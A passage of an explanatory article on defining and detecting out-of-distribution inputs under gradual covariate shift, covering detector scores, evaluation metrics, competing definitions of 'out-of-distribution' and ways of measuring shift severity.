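# Defining and detecting outliers under gradual covariate shift in machine learning

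## What are covariate shift, outliers and out-of-distribution inputs?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not belong with a model's training data, so that the system can withhold an answer or pass the case to a person. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer. A network trained only on cats and dogs divides its probability between "cat" and "dog" for any picture, even one that shows neither, and often puts nearly all of it on one of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%.

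Most training methods assume that the inputs a model receives in use follow the same probability distribution as its training inputs. That assumption can fail when a lens clouds over, a hospital buys a new scanner or daylight fades. Such changes often leave no clear line between old inputs and new ones. Researchers developed most detectors on tests with an obvious line, such as separating photographs of animals and vehicles from photographs of house numbers, and the field's vocabulary still reflects that clear separation.

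### Covariate shift and semantic shift

P(x) is the distribution of inputs x, such as which pictures a classifier receives and how often, and P(y|x) is the distribution of correct labels y for a given input. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier whose training pictures show a dog on grass. When it then receives a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, the input is unfamiliar but the correct label is still "dog".

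In semantic shift, inputs come from classes that the model never learned to recognise. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog". Both labels are wrong, even though the fox may well look more like the training dogs than the dog in the raincoat does.

Papers define semantic shift differently. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(y|x), whereas *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a change in P(y), the distribution of labels, which also changes P(x). The P(y|x) definition also covers cases where no new class appears but the correct label for the same input changes, as when a company rewrites its rules on which e-mails count as spam. Researchers usually call this concept drift. It is a separate problem because the inputs alone cannot reveal it. Below, "semantic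 shift" refers only to new classes.

### Outliers, out-of-distribution inputs and dataset shift

An outlier is a single input that deviates markedly from a reference set. Classical outlier detection, as Yang and colleagues describe it, has no separate training and test phases. The analyst has the whole dataset, treats the majority as the norm and picks out the inputs that deviate from it, for instance to clean the data before training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may be a legitimate draw from a thinly populated region of the training distribution.

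An OOD input comes from a different source than the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no mathematical definition of this in earlier work, so they proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used test suite. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any percentage below 100, some region contains more than that percentage of the new distribution's probability and practically none of the training distribution's. A photograph of a car is OOD in this sense for a dataset of animals. The definition assumes that the two sources barely overlap, which may not be true of training pictures and slightly blurred copies of them.

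Dataset shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and use. It is a property of a collection of data, so a single input cannot establish it. Tamang and colleagues use "OOD" in this sense. They call test data OOD if the two joint distributions differ at all, whereas Zhang and colleagues require near-total separation.

For a model that reads chest X-rays, an image of a patient with a rare spinal deformity is an outlier, even though the clinic and the machine have not changed. A knee X-ray uploaded by mistake is an OOD input. If the hospital starts to admit older patients, the population shifts, but each new X-ray may resemble one in the training set, so a detector that examines X-rays one at a time may flag none of them.

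Researchers grade OOD inputs as near-OOD or far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark counts other photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet-1K, they found similarity of meaning too ambiguous to use, so they sorted the test datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) instead describes a grouping by similarity of meaning. It lists iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as near-OOD, while OpenOOD v1.5 lists it as far-OOD. A detector's "near-OOD score" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which datasets were used. Researchers also disagree over whether a changed input from a known class, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, counts as in-distribution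 (ID).

### Two senses of "gradual"

Change can be gradual in severity from one input to another, as in a set of photographs blurred to five different strengths. The photographs don't need to be in any order in time. Change can also be gradual over time, when the population that the inputs are drawn from changes slowly.

At dusk, inputs range in severity and also change slowly over time, since each minute's frames are a little darker than the last. Either can happen without the other. A web service may receive photographs ranging from sharp to badly blurred in the same proportions all day, so the inputs cover a full range of severity while the population stays the same. A roadside camera's stream may change over several months from mostly summer scenes to mostly winter scenes without including a single severe input, because both kinds of scene are familiar from training.

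Slow change over time is not always covariate shift. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Warmer days change P(x), but rooftop solar panels can also change the demand at a given temperature, and so change P(y|x).

Research on drifting data streams, where inputs arrive in sequence, classifies drift by how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, a new distribution replaces the old one at a single moment. In incremental drift, the distribution passes through many small intermediate stages, as when a lens slowly clouds. In gradual drift, as that field defines it, the old and new sources alternate and the new one supplies a growing share, as when a hospital phases in a second scanner. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as winter conditions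 do every year. Gradual shift in the broad sense of change by small steps covers both incremental and gradual drift. Single inputs look different in the two cases, because during a scanner handover each image is either wholly old or wholly new in style.

### How a detector decides

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold, accepting inputs on one side and rejecting those on the other. Standard detectors score each input without using earlier ones, so they can measure how far an input is from the training data but not how fast the population is shifting.

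Engineers usually set the threshold from typical data alone, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what unusual inputs will occur. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a procedure for scores that measure distance. The engineer computes the distance for each of n reference inputs, sorts the results in ascending order, chooses a tolerated error rate α, and uses the distance at position n(1 − α) as the cut-off. With 10,000 reference inputs and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 9,500th distance in the list, and the detector rejects anything farther out. It therefore rejects about 5% of typical inputs even when nothing has changed, and this rate applies only to inputs that resemble the reference set.

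### The standard scores

The common scores are computed from different stages of the same network. An image classifier's second-to-last layer turns a picture x into a list of numbers, the feature vector h(x). The last layer converts the features into one number per class, the logits zᵢ(x). The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Each formula below is signed so that a higher score means a more typical input.

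Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the top class:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x), where pᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

MSP relies on networks tending to be less confident on strange inputs than on familiar ones, even when they are too confident on both. Although the network gave noise a probability of 91%, it mostly gave genuine digits higher ones, so MSP still ranked a random digit above a random noise image about 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP to separate a network's correct answers from its mistakes, and on CIFAR-10 it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 93% of the time. MSP has therefore been used for both new-class detection and failure detection from the start.

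Softmax discards some information. Adding ten to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so MSP depends only on the gaps between logits and not on their general level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ(x)/T)

T is a constant called the temperature, and setting it to 1 gives the simplest version. Training tends to lower the energy of typical inputs, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score. With T = 1, the logarithm of MSP equals E(x) + maxᵢ zᵢ(x). Typical inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms offset each other, which is why Liu and colleagues prefer energy on its own. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, while their negative energies were 11.19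 and 7.11. Current work still builds on the score. *TriScore* (2026) keeps the formula but first subtracts each class's average logit on typical data, because some classes receive large logits whatever the picture.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back from the logits to the features. They computed the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class and a single covariance matrix S, which records how widely the features spread around their class means in each direction, and scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

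M(x) = maxᵢ [ −(h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ) ]

The matrix S⁻¹ rescales distance by the usual spread of the training features, so a step in a direction where they vary widely adds much less to the distance than the same step in a direction where they hardly vary. Lee and colleagues tested this score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to keep 95% of typical pictures. MSP wrongly accepted 67.5% of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis score accepted 45.5%. Adjusting each input slightly and combining scores from several layers of the network reduced this to 3.6%, so most of the improvement came from these additions.

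The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud in feature space. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of a trained network and found that they did not. Their alternative assumes no shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, u(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th closest training input:

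score(x) = −‖u(x) − u₍ₖ₎‖

Here u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector, and Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. With the same network and threshold rule for both methods, their score missed an average of 29.2% of unusual inputs across five datasets, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

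Virtual-logit matching (ViM; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines the energy score with a measure of how far an input's feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features mainly vary.

Li and colleagues argue that this whole family of scores measures something other than membership in the training distribution, but they describe MSP, the oldest of the scores, as highly competitive on recent tests.

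### TPR, FPR, FPR@95 and AUROC

To test a detector, researchers assemble some inputs that it should accept and some that it should reject. Everything below counts the inputs to accept as the positives. Two rates then describe any given threshold:

- True positive rate (TPR), or retention rate: of the inputs the detector should accept, the share it accepts.
- False positive rate (FPR): of the inputs the detector should reject, the share it accepts.

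FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%. Lower values are better. Suppose a test contains 1,000 inputs to accept and 200 to reject, and the tester sets the threshold so that 950 of the 1,000 pass. If 60 of the 200 inputs to reject also pass, FPR@95 is 30%.

Papers differ on which inputs count as positives, so the convention needs stating. Liu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and the first version of *OpenOOD* (2022) all treat in-distribution inputs as the positives. OpenOOD v1.5 switched to OOD inputs a year later, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had already done in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). In that 2018 paper, the false positive rate at 95% is the share of ordinary inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. Suppose a detector accepts 30% of unusual inputs when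 it keeps 95% of typical ones, but must reject half of the typical ones to catch 95% of the unusual ones. Its false positive rate at 95% would be 30% under the first convention and 50% under the second. The medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) mixes the two conventions. It names OOD inputs as the positive class but measures FPR@95 at the point where 95% of in-distribution data pass.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies over its full range. The area under it equals the probability that a random input that should be accepted scores as more typical than a random input that should be rejected. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, provided the scores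 change sign when the labels are swapped.

FPR@95 and AUROC can lead to rather different conclusions about the same comparison, and both depend on which inputs the tester chose as the ones to reject. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, average FPR@95 over six datasets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on the house-number and texture datasets even though FPR@95 improved on both.

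## If inputs change by small steps, when do they become out-of-distribution?

Suppose someone blurs a sharp photograph of a dog from a classifier's training set very slightly, and repeats this a thousand times. No single step makes a visible difference, but the last picture is a brown smear that nobody would count as belonging with the training data. The original photograph is in-distribution, so if one such step can never turn an in-distribution picture into an out-of-distribution one, the smear must be in-distribution too.

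Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identify this as a sorites paradox, named after the ancient puzzle of how many grains of sand one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. The blurred dog illustrates graded severity, but the argument also applies to change over time, with days in place of steps of blur. Long and colleagues were mainly concerned with differences in meaning. Most benchmarks treat an image as OOD if its label is missing from the training labels, so an "African bush elephant" can count as OOD for a classifier that knows "African elephant".

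The IS-OOD benchmark measures how far an image has shifted instead of trying to settle whether it is out-of-distribution. This works well for comparing detectors, but a deployed detector still has to accept or reject each input, so someone has to choose a cut-off on the measured scale.

The paradox depends on "out-of-distribution" being vague. Under a precise definition, some particular step would make the input out-of-distribution. Researchers have used at least four candidate definitions, under which an input is out-of-distribution if it is drawn from a different distribution, lies outside the support of the training data, has low density, or is not typical.

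### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number and the training inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector rejects every input x with |x| above 1.96. The mean of the inputs then moves, but their spread and the correct label for each x stay the same, so this is covariate shift. The rows below can represent five groups of inputs with increasingly severe shift or one population at five dates.

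| Mean of the inputs | Share rejected | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 17.0% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 51.6% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 85.1% | 0.98 |

When the mean is 0.5, the change is unmistakable in a sample of a thousand inputs. Their average has a standard error of about 0.03, so it typically lies about 16 standard errors from zero. Yet 92% of individual inputs are still classified as typical. The last column gives the AUROC of an ideal detector that knows both distributions exactly and scores one input at a time.

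### Drawn from a different distribution

*Explanation Shift* (2023) defines a new dataset as OOD if its inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. Any shift is enough, however small. The inputs with mean 0.5 are OOD, and so are inputs with mean 0.01, although it would take about 90,000 of them to put their average three standard errors from zero. The definition is precise, but hardly any deployed system receives exactly its training distribution, so almost all data in use would be OOD.

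Like dataset shift, being OOD in this sense is a property of a collection. An input of 0.3 is about equally likely under both bell curves, so its value barely indicates which one it came from. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) nevertheless defines kinds of OOD samples by differences between distributions, including artificially corrupted copies of training images. A researcher who made the copies knows where each image came from, but a detector receives only the image.

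In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise "difference-in-distribution" as a definition of OOD. They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They separate four meaningful kinds of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Blurred copies of the training photographs seem to fit "transformed" best, while photographs of anything except the training classes seem closer to "complement". A method that copes with blur may not help with unknown objects, which is easy to miss when both are called "OOD". The paper offers a template that researchers can use to state which shifts their work covers.

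No method could cover every distribution that differs from the training distribution. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) shows that for any training distribution there is some other distribution on which learning makes the model's predictions worse. One remedy it describes is to consider only distributions within a certain distance of the original. A distribution then has to be far enough from the original to count as different, and someone still has to choose that threshold.

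### Outside the support of the training data

An input can be called OOD if it lies outside the distribution's support, which is roughly the set of inputs the distribution can produce. This definition has the advantage of applying to single inputs. In the worked example, however, nothing is ever OOD, not even an input of 50, because a bell curve gives every number some density. If the finite training set is used in place of the distribution, any photograph that is not an exact copy of a training photograph is OOD, including the dog after one step of blur. Adding a margin around each training example avoids both results, but the width of the margin has to be chosen.

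Support can also be a matter of degree. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the ε-weight ratio, which is the lowest value of training probability divided by probability in use, across every kind of input that makes up at least a share ε of the data in use. With ε = 0.05 and the mean at 0.5, the ratio is about 0.32, so anything that makes up 5% of the new inputs made up at least 1.6% of the training inputs. With the mean at 3, the ratio is about 0.00003. The paper proves that a learning guarantee carries over as long as the ratio is above zero, but notes that the ratio may be exactly zero in many cases of practical interest, because they include points that never occurred in training.

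Even with the mean at 3, the two distributions overlap heavily. Any region that contains 99% of the new inputs also contains at least 25% of the training inputs. A definition that required near-total separation would therefore exclude every shift in the table.

It is easier to tell whether an input lies outside the training distribution's support when inputs consist of discrete parts. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts a generated image as OOD if no training image has the same combination of concepts, and as "compositionally" OOD if each concept appeared in training but never in that combination. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives language models puzzles that require applying a sequence of operations to a string of letters, and grades each puzzle by whether the model met all, some or none of its operations in training. Blur has no such discrete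 parts, so treating "blurred" as a concept would require first choosing how much blur counts.

### Low density

A third option is to fit a model of the training density p(x) and call an input OOD if p(x) is low. In the worked example, this is the rule |x| > 1.96, because the bell curve gets steadily lower with distance from zero. A slightly shifted input usually counts as in-distribution.

Zhang and Wischik (2022) show in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* how the rule fails when the new inputs are less varied than the old ones. Suppose the new inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Their average log density under the training distribution is −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training inputs. The detector rates the new inputs as more typical than the training inputs and rejects almost none of them.

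This happens with real images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a generative model (one that learns the density of images and can produce new ones) trained on CIFAR-10. The model assigns higher density to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although it never generated one. Zhang and Wischik also cite evidence that such models tend to give visually complex images lower density. Blur removes detail, so a photograph could score as more typical with each step of blur, when under the definition it should score as less typical.

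Density also depends on how one measures the inputs. Replacing each x in the worked example with its percentile among the training inputs makes the training distribution uniform. No input then has low density, although the inputs contain the same information as before.

Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a reasonable test for outliers, but to decide whether an input came from another distribution, they recommend the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), where p_in is the training density and p_out the density of the alternative. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other score achieves a higher AUROC. With the mean at 0.5, the ratio is exp(0.5x − 0.125). An input at 1.5 is then 1.87 times as likely under the new distribution, and if the old and new sources supply equal numbers of inputs, it has a 65% chance of coming from the new one. The best possible AUROC is still only 0.64 because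 the two densities overlap so much, and a detector could improve on this only by using several inputs at once.

The likelihood ratio also requires knowing p_out, which engineers rarely do. Zhang and Wischik show that many published detectors in effect use a stand-in for p_out, such as a large collection of miscellaneous images. If the stand-in is a constant, the ratio reduces to the plain density rule. What counts as OOD therefore depends on the choice of p_out, and under gradual change the right choice keeps changing. *Expecting The Unexpected*, a 2023 study, similarly reports that existing detectors reliably catch only the kinds of unexpected input that their designers had planned for.

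### Not typical

The all-black image has high density but is not the kind of image the model produces. A LessWrong forum post, *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution*, explains the difference with loaded dice that show a six 58% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 rolls is 100 sixes. Rolling it would still be suspicious, because sequences with around 58 sixes are so much more numerous that nearly every real sequence is one of them.

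Information theory makes this precise with the typical set. An input's surprise is −log p(x), and the average surprise is the distribution's entropy. A single input is typical if its surprise lies within a small tolerance ε of the entropy. For a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each, the condition becomes:

½ · | ‖x‖² − d | ≤ ε

Typical inputs therefore lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d from the centre. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so if pictures followed such a distribution, the shell would have a radius of about 55, and the picture at the centre would be atypical despite having the highest density. The same rule gives odd results in one dimension, where with ε = 0.4 it accepts only inputs whose distance from zero is between 0.45 and 1.34, and so rejects zero itself.

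This definition can easily miss small shifts. Suppose that every one of the 3,072 numbers rises by 0.1, like a slight brightening of the whole picture. On average ‖x‖² rises by about 31, but its standard deviation among ordinary pictures is about 78, so most brightened pictures remain typical, even though their mean brightness has risen by more than five times its own standard deviation. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves a more general point by constructing distributions that differ from the training distribution but give a chosen statistic exactly the same spread of values. A detector that uses only that statistic can't distinguish them from the training distribution.

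Nalisnick and colleagues used typicality to test batches of inputs. Their test averages the surprise of M inputs and rejects the batch if the gap between that average and the training average is larger than for almost all random batches of held-out typical data. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and 100% of ten-image batches, with false alarms on about 1% of typical batches. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even when each contained 150 images. It also failed to separate CIFAR pictures from celebrity faces when the model was trained on the faces, because the average surprise was nearly the same for both.

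In the worked example, with the mean at 0.5, the batch test needs about 290 inputs before the gap typically reaches three standard errors. Averaging the inputs needs 36. Both results apply to the batch as a whole, which may contain many inputs that would be ordinary on their own.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out a theoretical difficulty as well: the typical set is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as distributions whose components are independent. Photographs don't fit that case, because their neighbouring pixels depend on each other. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) acknowledges criticism of the underlying hypothesis, but reports that a related score, based on how steeply the log density changes around an input, has done well on several benchmarks.

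### When covariate shift becomes semantic shift

None of these definitions uses labels, which seem to separate a new appearance, such as a blurred dog, from a new class, such as a fox. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that the OOD inputs of practical interest are those that differ in meaning, given a specified context. Without that context, the boundary between a new appearance and a new class is also unclear.

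*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier trained on two classes, "dog" and "vehicle", and then shown a cat. This looks like semantic shift because no training label fits the cat, but the classifier may equally well have learned to separate animals from vehicles. In that case the cat is an animal of unfamiliar appearance and "animal" is still the right answer, so the paper calls this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

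Three researchers ran into this problem while building a dataset of new classes for ImageNet-1K classifiers. To avoid it, they used a dictionary-like tree of concepts to find the most general rule that would still separate the training classes, then redefined the classes to match. Other ambiguities needed human judgement. Violins and violas look nearly identical in photographs, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a training class. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that they considered clearly new.

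Textbook definitions do not settle such cases. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts dog breeds that are missing from the training set as OOD for a classifier of cats and dogs. In a later paper, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long and colleagues argue that this depends on the training labels. They accept an unseen breed as OOD for a model trained on ImageNet-1K, which has separate classes for more than a hundred breeds, but consider it inappropriate to treat one as OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10, where every breed is labeled "dog".

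Their argument starts from a simplified case. There are k training classes, the inputs of class i follow a bell-shaped distribution with centre μᵢ and the same spread in every direction, and the classifier is linear. The semantic difference space S consists of all the directions in which the class centres differ:

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

The covariate space consists of all directions at right angles to S. The main theorem concerns two groups of inputs with centres μₐ and μ_b. If μₐ − μ_b has no component in S, the trained classifier's outputs have exactly the same distribution for both groups, however far apart the groups are in the covariate space.

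The cat example can be described with two features, one measuring how animal-like an object is and the other measuring traits that only cats have. Dogs are centred on (2, 0), vehicles on (−2, 0) and cats on (2, 5). The training classes differ only in the first feature, so S is the horizontal axis. Cats and dogs have the same position on this axis, so the classifier's outputs cannot separate them. Adding a "cat" class to the training data would extend S to the whole plane.

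The proof depends on weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Every training class has the same average position in the covariate space, so weights along the covariate directions don't help predict the label, and the penalty shrinks them towards zero. Long and colleagues also assume that the classifier's average predictions are balanced across classes and that each weight has the same sign as the correlation between its input and the prediction. The theorem covers only the classifier's outputs, so a separate detector that worked from the raw inputs could still distinguish cats from dogs.

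A shift confined to the covariate space can grow indefinitely without becoming detectable from the outputs, so the sorites argument depends on the direction of the steps as well as their number. For a shift within S, each step makes the inputs slightly easier to detect, but the theorem sets no threshold at which they become OOD, so the sorites problem remains unresolved.

Long and colleagues tested the idea by training the same type of network in two ways. One version had 100 dog breeds merged into a single "dog" class alongside 99 other classes, and the other had the 100 breeds as separate classes. They then tested how well 15 detection methods could tell 26 unseen breeds from the familiar ones. With the merged class, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53, close to guessing. With separate breeds, most methods scored above 0.70. The unseen breeds were the same in both tests, so the difference in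 scores came from the training task.

The separation is less clean for changes of style. Long and colleagues trained networks to name objects in five styles of picture and tested them on a sixth. MSP detected quick doodles with an AUROC of 0.80 and clip art with an AUROC of 0.53. The networks named 14.5% of objects correctly in the doodles and 61.7% in the clip art, so the change of style was easier to detect where the networks recognised fewer objects. For a network trained on ImageNet-1K, ten detectors reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.89 on artificially corrupted photographs and on artistic renditions of the training classes. In the idealised theory, purely covariate changes would be undetectable, but Long and colleagues suggest that training may have brought unintended factors into the semantic difference space.

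Their second theorem may point to another explanation. It extends the result to nonlinear models by limiting how strongly the output can respond to a covariate feature, and the limit shrinks to zero as the training loss does. The theorem assumes that the features are independent, that the model's response is constant across the region considered, and that this region contains a reasonable share of the training data. It therefore doesn't apply to blur far stronger than any in the training set.

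### The training distribution of a pretrained model

Every definition so far compares an input with the training data, which is difficult when a model was trained on a vast collection that its developers haven't disclosed. To measure shifts in IS-OOD, Long and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. They assumed that CLIP's training had covered all the images in their benchmark, so it could act as a neutral "referee". If they are right, the same photograph can be OOD for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K and in-distribution for CLIP. Outsiders cannot check the assumption because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set.

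Taken to its limit, this assumption leaves nothing outside the distribution, as one commenter on the LessWrong dice post observes about learners with data on every class. Another forum commenter, Randall, argues that any prompt to the language model GPT-5 is already out-of-distribution, because its training data contained no prompts to GPT-5. Both can be right, because the first argument is about whether the training data covered a kind of input and the second is about whether two distributions are identical. The commenter escher 1 takes "in distribution" to mean sufficiently similar to a task from the model's training. He or she asks how surprising success would be on a task that is 99%, 80% or 50% similar, but concedes that nobody has a scale for measuring similarity.

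When a model's training data is undisclosed, engineers can choose a reference set that they can inspect, such as the data they used to adapt the model to its task or a sample of inputs from a period when it worked well. "In-distribution" then means similar to that set, and they can use the set to calibrate a threshold. The model may still handle an out-of-distribution input correctly if its training data included many similar inputs.

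## How can the size of a shift be measured?

Setting a cut-off requires a scale. The simplest scales come from how researchers made or collected their test inputs, such as the strength of an artificial blur or the age of the people in a set of photographs. Other scales use distances between features inside a neural network. On most of these scales, "gradual" means that the shift's severity varies by degrees across inputs.

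### Severity levels

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, including blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation photographs. Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. The paper also introduced a smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C, made from CIFAR-10.

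A severity level is a setting of the program that alters the image, so level 3 fog has no defined relation to level 3 blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does. To compare classifiers, they add up the error rates E(s,c) on corruption c over the five levels s, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

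This makes the scores more comparable across corruptions, but the levels themselves still have no common meaning.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to calibrate the levels. It adds six corruptions that imitate sensor and transmission faults, with strengths chosen using two measures of image similarity. One of them, PSNR, depends on the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and corrupted images. Level 1 has a PSNR near 25 and level 5 has one of about 12 to 14, which correspond to typical errors of about 14 and 51 to 64 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Still, the new corruptions at level 5 were often harsher than the old ones, and the paper treats levels as comparable only within one type of corruption. PSNR alone could not have made them comparable, because brightening every pixel by 14 gives the same PSNR as making the image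 grainy with random noise that has a standard deviation of 14.

The same level can also affect a model differently from one corruption to another. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy began to fall visibly at level 3 for Gaussian noise and at level 4 for shot noise, another kind of random speckle. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. At that point the picture may no longer determine the label, so the change is not purely covariate shift.

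Even within one corruption, the effect of a setting depends on the picture. Brightening an already bright photograph makes objects harder to see, while brightening a dark one can make them easier to see. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore replaced the setting with an estimate of perceived change:

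Δ(x, x′) = max(0, 1 − VIF(x, x′))

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the visual information in the original image x survives in the altered image x′. The corresponding scale of visual change runs from 0 (no loss of quality) to 1 (all visual information lost). ImageNet-C's five settings cover only a limited part of this range. Shen and colleagues also tested 7,718 people and found that different types of noise affected people similarly but networks differently. Two changes that look equally large to people can therefore affect a model differently.

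VIF works only for pixel-level damage. For more realistic changes such as snowfall, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator in *CNS-Bench*. They trained a small set of additional weights for each combination of class and shift, multiplied those weights by a number s, and added them to the generator's own. Raising s adds more snow while keeping the scene largely the same. For each picture, they recorded the failure point, the smallest s at which a classifier gets the class wrong. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers could change with the type and severity of the shift, so tests at different strengths of snow may favour different models.

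A large s sometimes destroyed the object as well as changing the weather, so Dünkel and colleagues had to filter out such pictures. A filter based only on CLIP's match between image and text also removed 36% of the pictures that still showed the right class, while their combined filter removed 12% of them. The CLIP filter removed many of the hard pictures, which made the classifier look more robust than it was.

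### Age, year and brightness

Some natural shifts can be measured by an attribute that is already a number, such as age, year or brightness. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes three tests based on such attributes. In the first, a classifier learned to predict gender from photographs of 26-year-olds and then received progressively younger faces, down to age one. In the second, a classifier learned whether book reviews from 2005 were positive or negative and then received reviews from each later year up to 2014. In the third, a classifier predicted gender from hand X-rays that were darkened or brightened by a chosen factor. The review test follows change over time, while the other two grade the shift by severity.

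The table gives the AUROC for separating the shifted inputs from the original ones, first at a small shift and then at the largest.

| Shift | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, age 25 to age 1 | 0.50 to 0.81 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Reviews, 2006 to 2014 | 0.50 to 0.39 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
| X-ray brightness, 1.2 to 4.5 times | 0.52 to 0.85 | 0.59 to 0.98 |

Park and colleagues attribute the disagreement to where the shifted inputs end up in feature space. Younger faces moved into the gap between the two classes, where confidence fell, but they were still close to the training data. Later reviews moved away from both the training data and the class boundary, so the classifier became more confident about them and MSP rated them as more typical than the 2005 reviews. Brighter X-rays moved towards the boundary and away from the training data, and both scores detected them.

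Equal changes in the attribute, here the year, do not always produce equal shifts. Mahalanobis distance separated later reviews from those of 2005 with an AUROC of 0.57 for 2007, 0.54 for 2009 and 0.77 for 2014. Reviews from 2009 were therefore slightly harder to tell from those of 2005 than reviews from 2007 were.

### Distances between collections

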